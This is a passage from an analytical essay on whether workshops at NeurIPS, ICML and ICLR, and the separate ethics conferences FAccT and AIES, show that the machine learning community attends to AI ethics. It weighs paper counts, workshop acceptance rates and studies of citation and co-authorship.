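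Ngo reports that discussion of privacy had "increasingly shifted into the main track". The number of main-track privacy papers rose from 15 in 2021 to 27 in 2022, but it had hardly changed in the two years before. The numbers are small and the main track also grew by 14%, so the increase could easily be chance.

The number of fairness papers grew in both the workshops and the main track, with workshop papers nearly tripling between 2018 and 2022. This doesn't fit the simple version of the hypothesis, in which papers leave the workshops for the main track. It could still fit a looser version, in which workshops keep attracting newcomers and some of their work moves to the main track each year.

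The timing is the best evidence for incubation in these figures. Workshop papers on fairness jumped from 24 to 109 in 2018, and main-track papers more than doubled the following year. Workshop papers on causal inference peaked in 2019, and main-track papers more than doubled in 2020. We would expect this if researchers tried out ideas at a workshop and then developed them into full papers.

But workshops accept short reports of unfinished work, so a new topic will tend to appear there before it appears in the main track, whether or not the workshops helped it move. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since it rests on two sharp increases in small numbers of papers.

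### Following papers from workshop to publication

A better test would track where individual workshop papers ended up. Nobody seems to have done this for AI workshops, but a study of rejected papers shows how it could work. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, searched an academic database for all 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, looking for papers with similar titles that included the original contact author. They found 680 of the papers. Of these, 427 had appeared at another venue, which is about a third of all the rejected papers. The true figure may be higher, because the search would miss papers whose titles had changed a lot.

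Only 15 of the rejected papers appeared at a later NeurIPS. Far more went to AAAI (72), whose deadline was six days after the NeurIPS decisions, and to AISTATS (57), a conference on AI and statistics. If workshop papers follow the same pattern, most of those that reach a main track do so at a different conference, and comparing NeurIPS workshops with the NeurIPS main track will miss them. The pattern may differ, though, because many workshop papers are early drafts, while the rejected papers were finished enough to submit to the main track.

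*Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) summarises several studies, which estimate that between a quarter and a third of computer science conference papers become journal articles. This is only a rough comparison for workshop papers moving to the main track, because researchers have less need to publish a conference paper again. They have a stronger reason to try with a non-archival workshop paper, but it may be less likely to be accepted.

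If a team presents a study at a workshop in December 2021 and an expanded version in the main track a year later, Ngo counts it once in each year, because her method does not match the two versions. Adding up the years therefore overstates how much research there was. The main-track paper is also not evidence of additional interest in the topic, because it comes from the same project.

This overlap can't change the overall picture much within NeurIPS, which had 71 main-track papers and 310 workshop papers on fairness in 2022. With no overlap, 81% of the projects would have appeared only in workshops. If every main-track paper had a workshop counterpart, the share would be 77% (239 of 310).

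Publication elsewhere could matter much more. If a third of the 310 workshop papers later appeared in full at ICML, AAAI, FAccT or another venue, about 207 would never have got beyond a workshop. The other 103 would still look in the NeurIPS figures as if they hadn't either.

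## Arguments for and against treating workshops as evidence of attention

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared Chinese and European principles for AI ethics and looked for common ground in research. They cited more than 50 workshops and conferences on AI ethics held since 2017 as evidence that AI researchers were working on the subject. They also wrote that each leading AI conference has at least one ethics-related "workshop, tutorial, theme track or topic of interest" every year.

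Fung and Etienne's appendix doesn't fully support this. It has no entry for ICLR or IJCAI in 2020 or for ICML in 2021, and ICML's only entry for 2020 is a "topic of interest", a subject on which the conference invited papers. They say the list is incomplete, but even a complete list wouldn't settle whether a workshop on ethics shows that the AI community pays attention to ethics or only that the people at the workshop do.

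### A community's attention and its members' attention

Suppose 80 of the 15,000 people at a conference spend a day discussing fairness in a workshop. Some of the community is then paying attention to fairness, but the other 14,920 people may never think about it.

How much attention a research community as a whole gives a topic depends on commitment and reach. Commitment is the shared resources the community devotes to the topic, such as reviewers' time, space in the programme, prizes and jobs. Reach is the extent to which people who work on other topics follow the results. A small group can study a subject for years in its own time without either.

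By this definition, a paper in the main track doesn't prove that the community is paying attention either. Specialists write it, the area chair tries to find reviewers who know the subject, and everyone else can ignore it. Main-track papers involve more commitment than workshop papers but don't necessarily reach more people, so it would be unfair to dismiss workshops for a lack of reach that the main track might share.

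### Self-selected audiences

People who go to a privacy workshop mostly care about privacy already, so a full room doesn't show that anyone else is interested. The organisers are self-selected too, and they choose the speakers. In the blog post *workshops and mini conferences* (2016), a co-organiser of a NIPS workshop on dialogue systems describes setting aside 280 minutes for invited talks, 60 for a panel and 80 for contributed papers. The post warns that organisers of such workshops may simply invite their friends, in which case the programme reflects the interests of one social circle.

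Under rules from Zamzmi and colleagues, NeurIPS now bars organisers from giving talks at their own workshops and bars their PhD students and postdocs from submitting papers to them. If a workshop is part of a series, its organisers should include people who haven't run it before.

A better reply is that main-track audiences are self-selected as well. Nobody can look at more than a small fraction of 5,000 papers, and someone who stops at a poster on fairness was probably already interested in it. Workshop visitors at least stay for hours instead of minutes. According to the 2016 post, many people at NIPS attended only the workshops, though its author gives no figures.

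Self-selection would be an argument against workshops in particular if they drew narrower audiences than main-track papers on the same topic. Nobody seems to have compared the two audiences.

### Papers that earn little credit

Berger's *CSRankings* ranks computer science departments by the papers their faculty publish at selective conferences. Its *FAQ* doesn't mention workshops, but its rules exclude almost all workshop papers. The ranking includes only the very top conferences in each area and only papers of at least six pages, while many workshops accept four-page papers. NeurIPS doesn't include workshop papers in its proceedings.

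Keselman (2019), in *Venue Analytics*, objects to rankings that give a paper one point at a listed venue and none anywhere else. Keselman instead estimates a separate value for each of 11,255 venues, using data on who holds faculty posts, wins grants and earns high salaries. But this method also leaves out papers shorter than six pages, so most short workshop papers would still receive no credit.

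Some departments refer to CSRankings. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, a list of venues the department considers acceptable, puts an asterisk next to the conferences that CSRankings includes.

The lack of credit for workshop papers is good evidence of the community's low commitment to ethics, since a community that wanted more work on the subject could reward it. But a researcher who writes a paper for almost no reward probably cares about the subject more than someone who needs the paper for promotion. This is limited evidence of commitment, because a four-page paper takes much less work than a full one and may be a draft of something the author hopes to publish in a main track later.

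Workshop papers can earn little credit and still be read. *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (Mohammad, 2020) compared citations for 26,949 papers from 1965 to 2016. Workshop papers received fewer citations than papers at the five top language-processing conferences, but had a higher mean and median than papers at lesser conferences. Because there were so many workshop papers, more of them had reached ten citations than papers from any one of the top conferences.

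These results may not carry over to NeurIPS, because workshops at the language-processing conferences publish proceedings. Mohammad's citation data also covered only papers by people with a Google Scholar profile and at least three papers in the field's archive, which leaves out many occasional contributors. No comparable study of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR workshops seems to exist. Such a study would be hard to do well, because when a workshop paper becomes a conference paper, other researchers usually cite the later version.

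### Papers that are easy to get accepted

In *Your NeurIPS Workshop was Accepted*, McAllister and Gal (2023) tell organisers that workshops generally accept 50 to 90% of submissions and that reviewing is optional. They suggest setting the deadline after the main track announces its decisions, to attract rejected papers. In 2023 the main track notified authors on 22 September, and the recommended workshop deadline was 29 September. A fairness paper that the community's reviewers had rejected from the main track could therefore be under consideration at a workshop a week later, and then be counted as a sign of the community's attention.

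Workshop papers also require very little from the conference. The conference has to supply 150 reviews for 50 fairness papers in the main track, at three reviews each. If the same papers go to a workshop, it supplies a room and a few reviews of the proposal (at least two at NeurIPS in 2026), and the workshop's organisers find any reviewers the papers need.

This allows workshops to grow very large. Sui, Alquier and colleagues (2025) added up the organisers' estimates in *Workshops at ICLR 2025* and expected 3,685 submissions to 40 workshops, about 92 each. At the acceptance rates McAllister and Gal describe, the workshops would have accepted between 1,800 and 3,300 of them. The main track accepted 3,703 papers that year, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*.

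In their defence, workshops deliberately set a low bar for papers. McAllister and Gal advise organisers to consider ignoring a reviewer's vote to reject if the idea is new and the only complaint is weak experiments. Getting a workshop accepted is harder than getting a paper into one, so the number of workshops on ethics is better evidence of commitment than the number of papers at them, which mainly shows how many individual researchers are interested.

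### Workshops that disappear

In 2022 NeurIPS had a workshop called "Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy". None of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS accepted for 2026 has "fairness" or "ethics" in its title. A main track is very unlikely to lose a subject so completely in four years, because thousands of authors determine its contents.

Workshop counts are noisy partly because they are small. If a conference has an average of seven ethics workshops a year, the standard deviation from chance alone is about √7 ≈ 2.6, or 38% of the average. If 4.2% of the 5,290 main-track papers at NeurIPS in 2025 were about ethics, that is 222 papers, with a standard deviation of about 15, or 7%. Chance could easily explain a fall from seven workshops to four, but a proportional fall in main-track papers would need another explanation.

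The rules for workshops also encourage turnover. ICML tells organisers that the first or perhaps second workshop on a theme is more likely to succeed than one in a long-running series, because it wants to make room for new people and themes. NeurIPS treats membership in a series as irrelevant, and *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, gives the same rule for ICLR. But both conferences ask how a workshop differs from earlier ones. A workshop can therefore disappear while interest in its subject is still growing.

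Some workshop series also move between conferences. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists the second workshop on "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", which met in July. The third will be at NeurIPS this month. "Trustworthy AI for Good" is also on both programmes. Following a theme across several conferences and years would remove much of the noise, but the objection would still partly hold, since hosting a workshop one year does not commit a conference to anything the next.

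### Workshops as a substitute for change

Critics can also argue that ethics workshops do harm because they might reduce the number of ethics papers in a conference's main track. People who would otherwise press for main-track reviewers who understand ethics may be satisfied with a workshop. Reviewers can suggest that an ethics paper belongs in a workshop, and chairs can mention the workshop whenever someone complains about the programme.

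It is plausible that workshops draw fairness papers away from the main track, but there seems to be no direct evidence of this. Between 2018 and 2022, fairness papers became more common in both the workshops and the main track at NeurIPS, which is not what one would expect if workshops were drawing them away. Still, growing interest in fairness could have raised both numbers and hidden a smaller loss of main-track papers to workshops.

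ICML's selection process suggests a way to test whether workshops relieve pressure on the main track to cover a subject or help the subject mature. For 2026, the workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, shortlisted about 70 proposals, all of which they thought would make great workshops, and accepted 44. Someone could compare how the number of main-track papers changes over the next few years for the accepted topics and for the 26 or so rejected ones. The accepted topics should grow more slowly if workshops relieve pressure, and faster if workshops help a subject mature. Because the chairs chose partly by topic, the comparison would have to account for how fast each topic was already growing.

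Even if workshops do delay changes to the main track, that doesn't show they are poor evidence of attention. A community could be sincerely interested in ethics and still put off changing its main track because its ethics workshop was going well.

### Competition for places

The best argument for counting workshops is that conferences turn most of them down:

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
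|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICML 2025 | about 150 | 33 | about 22% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |

The ICLR and NeurIPS figures for 2026 leave out invalid proposals. ICLR received 151 proposals in total. For comparison, ICLR's main track accepted 27% of its submissions that year, by Paper Copilot's count.

Competition makes each accepted workshop better evidence of wide interest. Suppose that ten teams propose workshops on a popular topic, while one team proposes a workshop on something that few others care about. In 2022, when NeurIPS accepted 59% of proposals, the popular topic would almost certainly have got at least one workshop, and the other topic would have had a 59% chance. The popular topic was only 1.7 times as likely to appear on the programme. With an acceptance rate of 22%, the chances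 are

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92% for the popular topic, and 22% for the other

so the popular topic is about four times as likely to appear.

This calculation wrongly assumes that every proposal has the same chance. Chairs try to cover many subjects, so the tenth proposal on a crowded topic has worse odds than the only proposal on a rare one. At ICML in 2026, at least 60 proposals, almost a quarter of the total, had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and Neu and Paquette accepted only a handful. They mention philosophy, ethics and governance among the less common subjects. Ethics may therefore have benefited from the chairs wanting variety, and the list of accepted workshops is better evidence of what they thought the community should hear about than of what most of its members wanted to discuss.

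Accepting a workshop is a form of commitment, since the chairs act for the conference. ICML requires a workshop's subject to be relevant to a significant fraction of its community, and its two workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, rejected proposals that failed this test. But they had no outside reviewers, and they say that some of their final choices reflected their "personal taste as scientists". NeurIPS used 353 reviewers and ICLR used 74, so acceptance there involves the judgement of more people.

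The number of workshops a conference accepts also depends on how much room it has. ICLR accepted 20 of 103 proposals in 2024 and 40 of 122 in 2025, when it held workshops on two days and had room for twice as many. The number of ethics workshops could have doubled that year without any change in interest in ethics, so it is safer to compare their share of the workshop programme.

### How many workshops are about ethics or safety

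Both NeurIPS and ICLR name the social effects of AI among the subjects on which they invite workshop proposals. Here is a count of the accepted workshops whose titles clearly concern ethics or AI safety in three recent programmes:

| Programme | Titles listed | Ethics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| ICML 2026 | 43 | 4 | 3 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 11 (5.9%) |

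The seven ethics workshops at NeurIPS include two on privacy and one each on child safety, AI for peace, trustworthy AI for good, responsible communication of biomedical research, and human identity in the age of AI. The four at ICML are on governance, culture, trustworthy AI for good, and what philosophers and machine learning researchers mean by "trustworthy". Safety includes alignment, security against misuse, watermarks for AI-generated content, and interpretability work that mainly aims to understand AI systems.

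By Silva and Oduro's count, 4.2% of main-track papers at the large general conferences in 2025 were about ethics and 6.4% were about safety. Ethics has a slightly larger share of the workshops, 11 of 185 (5.9%), but the difference could be due to chance. If each workshop had a 4.2% chance of being about ethics, about eight would be expected, and 11 or more would occur about one time in six.

A workshop's title is weak evidence of what happens there, and other readers would classify some workshops differently. Adding about ten borderline cases, such as "AI for Law", "Building Trust in LLMs" and a workshop on financial AI that mentions responsible AI, would raise the ethics share to around 11%. Ethics papers can also appear at workshops on other subjects, and ethics workshops may be larger or smaller than average. But the strict count gives no sign of a large workshop programme on ethics alongside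 a main track that ignores the subject. In 2022, fairness papers were probably more concentrated in the workshops than this.

### Work that the main track tends to turn away

Some ethics research doesn't look like a typical machine learning paper. It may analyse a law, examine a concept or describe a problem that nobody yet knows how to measure. ICML asks for workshops that focus more on new ideas, open problems and interdisciplinary subjects than the main conference does. Its 2026 programme included "Philosophy Meets Machine Learning", "Technical AI Governance Research" and "AI for Law". One workshop on philosophy makes up 2% of that programme, whereas Silva and Oduro classified less than half a percent of main-track papers under normative and philosophical foundations.

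A count of main-track titles would miss this kind of interest. But it is unclear how often main-track reviewers reject such papers, since authors may expect a rejection and never submit them. The workshop's value as evidence also depends on the reasons for rejection. If reviewers reject a philosophical paper because it has no experiments, the workshop is evidence of an interest that the main track has no good way of showing. If they reject it because they don't think the subject belongs in their field, the workshop shows only that a minority disagrees.

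Researchers should be able to tell these cases apart at ICLR, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers. Paper Copilot counts 8,418 rejections for 2026, excluding withdrawn papers. Researchers could compare reviewers' complaints about the rejected ethics papers with those about other rejected papers that had similar scores.

### Speed and growth

Workshops can also respond sooner. For ICML 2026, organisers had to propose a theme by 13 February, about five months before the workshops began on 10 July. The suggested deadline for papers was 24 April, 11 weeks before the workshops. At NeurIPS this year, the suggested deadline is 15 weeks before the first workshops. Araujo and colleagues encourage ICLR workshops to take very short papers on late-breaking developments, partly to attract people who don't normally publish at machine learning conferences.

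If a new kind of model creates a new kind of harm in the spring, researchers can hold a workshop on it the same year. Main-track papers on it will appear later, and it would be a mistake to read the delay as indifference. This explanation doesn't apply to older subjects. NeurIPS held its first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in 2014, so by 2022 the need for speed could no longer explain why four fifths of its fairness papers were in workshops.

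Workshops may also build up a group of researchers who later write for the main track. There is little evidence that this happens regularly, and even a clear case would be evidence of later attention, not of attention when the workshop was held. If a workshop led to 50 main-track papers five years later, nobody could have distinguished it at the time from one that led to none.

### Four imagined topics

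These arguments are easier to weigh with examples. Imagine a conference with 5,000 main-track papers and 60 workshops, and four topics with these invented numbers:

| Topic | Main-track papers | Workshops | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 400 | 5 | The community is paying a lot of attention |
| Faster sampling algorithms | 200 | 0 | The topic is established, and its specialists don't need a separate meeting |
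| Working conditions of data labellers | 10 | 3 | A committed group exists, but the community's attention is uncertain |
| Noise from data centres | 10 | 0 | Few people are interested, or they publish elsewhere |

Workshops are some evidence of attention. Data labellers and data-centre noise have equally few main-track papers, but data labellers seem to receive more attention. Three teams competed successfully for space to discuss them, and the conference gave the subject a twentieth of its workshop programme.

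Sampling algorithms have no workshop, yet they clearly receive more attention than data labellers. Reviewers have spent far more time on them, many more people have built careers on them, and the results have been published. So a few workshops can't make up for a large difference in attention in the main track.

For a topic like data labellers, other evidence has to show which explanation is correct. If the topic is simply new, the number of main-track papers on it should increase within a few years. If reviewers dislike the form of the papers, many good ones should be among the rejected submissions. If a small group is sustaining the topic by itself, the same names will appear at all three workshops and in next year's proposals. If the researchers prefer another conference, their full papers will be there.

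The workshop objection depends on ethics having had few papers in the main track but plenty in workshops in 2018. That was hardly true of NIPS yet. Ngo counted only 24 papers on fairness in the 2017 workshops and found that the big jump came in December 2018, three months after Prates and colleagues had published their paper. For most of the period they studied, there was probably little work on ethics in either the main track or the workshops at NIPS.

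### Whether the 2018 reply answers the objection

Prates and colleagues respond to the objection that there were workshops on ethics by stressing that ethics had been missing from the main tracks. This defends their count, but not their larger conclusion about the community's attention. Critics already know that workshops aren't part of the main track, and the reply doesn't explain why workshops shouldn't count as evidence of attention.

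Prates and colleagues could have offered good reasons to give workshops less weight, though not to ignore them. A main-track paper takes more of the conference's resources than a workshop paper and does more for its author's career, and the main track varies less by chance from year to year. These reasons all concern commitment, and including them would have made the reply a reasonable argument.

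The reply is weaker on whether workshops reach people who work on other subjects. Prates and colleagues grant that workshops "may raise awareness among researchers and professionals", and some of those people may work on other subjects. They would need to show that workshops didn't reach such people, or that reaching them matters less than commitment, and they do neither. They also didn't count workshops, which would have been their simplest answer, since the low numbers for 2017 would have supported their argument.

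The 2018 reply doesn't refute the workshop objection, because it only restates the view that main tracks matter more. That view is probably right about commitment, but it needed an argument.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

Information about who takes part in workshops would be more useful than longer lists of workshops, which would add little. Suppose 300 people write papers for fairness workshops in a given year. If 200 of them usually publish on other subjects, the workshops are reaching well beyond the specialists, and it is harder to argue that they don't make up for a small main-track presence. If 280 of them publish only on fairness, and most were there the year before, that argument is much stronger.

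Most of the data for such a study already exist. NeurIPS requires workshops that accept papers to manage them on OpenReview, a website for peer review, and ICLR requires its workshops to make accepted papers public there. A researcher could match the names on workshop papers to those on main-track papers. NeurIPS also requires the organisers of recurring workshops to report how many submissions, accepted papers and attendees they had last time. If it published these figures by topic, anyone could check whether ethics workshops were growing faster or slower than the rest.

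Influence on other research would be even stronger evidence. If papers on language models or computer vision regularly cited work from ethics workshops, or used a test first presented at one, that would count heavily against the 2018 claim. A search for such citations would have to include later versions of the workshop papers.

Conferences could also publish the number of proposals on each subject, as Neu and Paquette did for agents. Eleven ethics workshops out of 185 could mean that few researchers were interested enough to propose one, or that many proposed one and the chairs turned most of them down.

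## Whether separate ethics conferences are a success or an exit

The two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, first met in February 2018, seven months before Prates and colleagues published their paper. From then on, researchers could send a full paper on ethics to one of these conferences instead of the main track of a general one. This option might make a shortage of ethics papers in the main tracks matter less, but it might also make the shortage worse.

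### How the two conferences began

FAccT began as a one-day NIPS workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held in Montreal on 12 December 2014. According to NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, they were responding to a White House report on big data that called for more technical expertise to stop discrimination. They asked how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminating, and how someone could test whether an existing classifier complied with a policy. Two years later, Hardt took up the first question in the NIPS main track as a co-author of "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning".

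*Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe, is by a workshop participant who left a job in 2011 to study these questions and knew of nobody else working on them at the time. At the workshop, the participant found people from law, computer science and policy exchanging ideas.

Barocas then chaired a separate conference at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. It built on the NIPS workshop and on similar ones about recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. In its press release, the conference announced 17 reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 attendees, and said it would bring a "burgeoning technical research community" together with scholars from law and the social sciences. The committee gave one best paper award to a technical paper on how much accuracy a fair classifier loses,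 and the other to a case study of software that helps to screen calls about child maltreatment in a Pennsylvania county. In the blog post *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* (2018), an attendee wrote that anyone who took the event for a computer science conference would be "half right", since many of the committee chairs were law professors. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and took its present name, ACM FAccT, after the 2020 meeting.

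The workshop, known as FAT/ML, continued for a while alongside the conference. It called for papers for a fifth edition in Stockholm in July 2018.

AIES has a different history, because two established associations created it. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced that AAAI and ACM would hold it alongside AAAI's conference in New Orleans, on 2 and 3 February 2018. The programme chairs were an AI researcher, an economist and a philosopher, and a lawyer had yet to be found to join them. The topics included bias and jobs, but also "human-level AI" and "controlling AI", which many people would now call safety. The AIES call for papers gave authors the option of publishing just a one-page abstract in the proceedings, so that those from fields that prefer journals could still publish the full paper in one.

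Both groups of organisers said they were starting a separate conference because the subject needed other disciplines, and both chose committees to match. Neither said that the main tracks had been turning ethics papers away, though announcements meant to attract people would be unlikely to mention this. But AAAI helped to found AIES and held it alongside its own conference, so it is hard to describe AIES as an exit by ethics researchers.

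### What each reading predicts

A separate, reviewed conference can be seen as a sign that ethics has become an established research topic. Papers there are formally published, unlike workshop papers at NeurIPS, and the reviewers know the subject. A lawyer or sociologist can take part without writing a machine learning paper.

On the other reading, ethics has left the conferences where technical work is judged. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) asked 918 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers for criticisms of the conference. Some respondents feared that it might isolate researchers concerned with values "from the main body of the technical community". Only 60 people replied, so the survey can't show how common this fear was.

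The two readings lead to different predictions:

| | If the conferences are a success | If they are an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Where papers appear | Ethics papers keep growing at general conferences too | Ethics papers move to the ethics conferences |
| Who writes in both places | Many ethics authors still publish at general conferences | Authors stop publishing at general conferences once they have their own |
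| Who cites whom | Papers at general conferences use the results | Ethics papers mostly cite one another |

The success reading could be right about some kinds of ethics research and the exit reading about others.

### Ethics papers have not moved out

For ethics research as a whole, the first test counts against the view that separate conferences are an exit. Silva and Oduro found that 65.8% of ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared at general conferences. The share at the three ethics conferences (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025.

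Part of that fall happened because the general conferences grew faster. They went from 23,241 papers in the first three years to 44,341 in the last three, while the ethics conferences went from 640 to 1,068. If about 85% of the papers at the ethics conferences were about ethics in both periods, this difference in growth alone would have lowered those conferences' share of all ethics papers from 40% to about 37%. The rest happened because ethics papers rose from about 3.5% to 4.3% of the papers at the general conferences.

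These figures start two years after FAccT and AIES did, so they would miss a wave of papers leaving the main tracks in 2018 or 2019. Ngo's count of NeurIPS titles covers those years and shows that the share of fairness papers in the main track rose. The new conferences therefore didn't empty the main track of fairness research, though it might have had even more without them.

### Authors who publish in both places

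In *Are AI Ethics Conferences Different and More Diverse*, Acuna and Liang (2021) compared 381 papers from FAccT and AIES with 14,179 from ten large computer science conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, all from 2018 to 2020. They found that 25% of researchers who published at the ethics conferences had also published at the computer science ones, but only 0.92% of those who published at the computer science conferences had also published at the ethics ones.

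The 0.92% overlap mostly reflects the difference in size between the two groups, though Acuna and Liang call it very small and take it as a sign that the ethics conferences were not drawing people away. If the same people make up 25% of ethics authors and 0.92% of computer science authors, there were only about 3.7 ethics authors for every 100 computer science authors (0.92 / 0.25 ≈ 3.7). Even if every ethics author had published in both places, the overlap would have been 3.7% of computer science authors.

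The 25% is more informative, but it doesn't settle the matter either. The other 75% includes philosophers and lawyers who would never have written for ICML, and any computer scientists who had stopped. Acuna and Liang also assigned each author to the field they had published in most over ten years. At the ethics conferences, about 70% belonged to computer science or AI, compared with 88% at the others. So a large group of computer scientists at FAccT and AIES published nothing at the ten conferences in those three years. Some of them may have left, but others probably work in areas such as human–computer interaction, which has its own conferences. Telling them apart would require checking where they published before 2018.

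In this comparison, researchers at Chinese institutions were almost absent from the ethics conferences. They accounted for 19% of authorships at the computer science conferences, but for only eight authorships at FAccT and AIES over the three years. The US share was 42% at the computer science conferences and 74% at the ethics ones. At least until 2020, then, a debate held only at the ethics conferences would have left out most of the second-largest national group in the field.

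### Citations

The evidence from citations is weaker. Acuna and Liang report that computer science papers cited ethics conference papers more often each year, while ethics conference papers relied less and less on computer science. Neither trend is statistically significant, although the first is close (p = 0.051, compared with p = 0.543 for the second).

Citations to FAccT and AIES would also be expected to increase whatever the conferences' influence, because in early 2018 they had produced almost no papers to cite, and each year added more. A fairer measure would be citations per available paper, compared with the same figure for a technical speciality that started a conference at about the same time.

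The direction of citations matters in judging whether separate ethics conferences are an exit. If ethics papers cite technical work but technical papers don't cite ethics work, ethics researchers are still following the main tracks but not influencing them. Acuna and Liang measured citations in both directions but report only trends, so their results don't show how much either group cited the other.

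### Ethics researchers and safety researchers

Safety is now a larger subject than ethics at the general conferences, and the two share some problems, such as how to supervise systems that nobody fully understands. If ethics researchers had lost touch with technical work, they would probably have few links with safety researchers. Two studies have examined these links.

Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom. From 20,690 people who had written papers on ethics or safety, they kept the 4,564 with at least two such papers. They labelled each person by whether the keywords in their papers came mainly from the ethics list or the safety list. Of the collaborations, 83.1% were between two people on the same side. Judging from the study's other percentages, the figure would be about 51% if people chose their co-authors regardless of side.

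The 83.1% probably overstates the divide, because a joint paper counts towards each co-author's label. If a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher write two papers together and have no others in the collection, they will get the same label, and their partnership will count as a collaboration within one side. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the problem. A better method would label each author using only the papers written without the other. By the study's own classification, 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists, which doesn't suggest two isolated communities.

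They also measured the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of no more than five collaborations. It was 16.9% for pairs with one ethics and one safety researcher, compared with 21.5% when the ethics and safety labels were shuffled. The two groups are further apart than chance would explain, but the gap is modest.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the fields as fragile. The best-connected 5% of authors (the abstract says "papers", but the results are for authors) lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two sides. The figure is still 86.4% when the labels marking each author's side are shuffled, so a few prolific people connect the whole network, not just the two fields.

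Separate conferences are unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining gap between safety and ethics research. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers and almost two thirds of ethics papers appeared at the general conferences, so most papers in both fields are already in the same proceedings. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funding and departments, and recommend joint tracks and workshops. They could test the role of conferences with their own data. If separate conferences keep the fields apart, ethics researchers who publish at FAccT and AIES should have fewer safety co-authors than those who publish at NeurIPS or ACL.

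Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 3,555 papers, about half from FAccT and AIES and half on safety. They used a language model to score the full texts on how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. The model put 95.4% of the papers in a category called disengagement. Of the ethics papers, 75% never referred to safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics.

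"Disengagement" is a misleading name for this result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the label whenever both its scores are low. A paper on error rates in medical software would qualify because safety was irrelevant to it. Most papers in any speciality don't discuss most other specialities, and the study has no comparison group to show whether 75% is unusual.

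The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled a sample of papers, their labels agreed only moderately with the model's (kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields). The kappas rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their labels, but the revised labels were no longer an independent check.

The 163 papers outside the large category include 59 that try to connect the two fields and 32 that reject the other field's view of the problem. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's view (1.48% compared with 0.34%). About 31% of the connecting papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones, and many apply a safety method to the question of whose values a system should follow. None deals with making models robust to attack,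 a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers. The two fields seem to connect when a technical method requires someone to make a moral choice first.

All the ethics papers in this study come from FAccT and AIES, so the study can't show whether separate conferences caused the silence. Testing that would require running the same analysis on ethics papers from the general conferences. If well over 25% of those papers referred to safety research, the exit reading would gain some support.

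### Which kinds of ethics research enter the main tracks

In their first years, the ethics conferences published a lot of work that could have appeared at a general one. Laufer and colleagues coded the 224 papers at FAccT from 2018 to 2021 and found that 69% dealt with fairness and only 26% with accountability. They classified 61% as science or engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or arts. Most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes between groups, which researchers can measure. Very few were about fair procedures, and little of the work on accountability dealt with regulation. One respondent to the survey couldn't remember reading a FAccT paper that had nothing to do with machine learning. Work on law, social science and ethics became more common over the four years.

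*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) examined 526 papers from FAccT and AIES over the same period. It classed 52% of them as concrete, meaning they discussed an existing use of AI or the people it affected. The rest treated ethics in the abstract, for instance as a mathematical definition or a thought experiment. Overall, 40% of the papers did not mention AI affecting some people worse than others, though that share fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021.

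The 40% is partly a result of what AIES set out to cover. In 2018, 70% of its papers didn't mention unequal effects, compared with 2 of about 16 at FAccT. But a paper on controlling human-level AI could fit the AIES call for papers without mentioning them. Birhane and colleagues believe that ethics research should start from the people AI harms most, and they judged the papers by that standard. Someone who thinks abstract work is useful could accept their figures without being troubled by them.

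By the 2020s, the two kinds of conference were publishing different ethics research. Acuna and Liang had earlier found that FAccT and AIES covered topics absent from the computer science conferences, and Silva and Oduro found the same for 2020 to 2025. Governance, participation and accountability were much more prominent at FAccT and AIES than at NeurIPS and ICML, where many of the ethics papers are about privacy.

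The difference is greatest for research on race. Silva and Oduro identified 254 papers with race as a central or substantial topic, and 139 of them (55%) appeared at the three ethics conferences. Those conferences published 34% of all ethics papers in the study, so about 87 of the race-focused papers would have appeared there if they had followed the same pattern. The conferences' share of all papers, 2.5%, is a worse baseline because nearly every paper they publish is about ethics.

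The general conferences also differ a lot from one another. The last column of this table allows for how much ethics and safety research each group publishes:

| Conferences | Race-focused papers | Frequency among all papers | Share of ethics and safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT, AIES, EAAMO | 139 | 1 in 12 | 9% |
| ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 85 | 1 in 172 | 5% |
| NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI | 30 | 1 in 1,766 | 0.9% |

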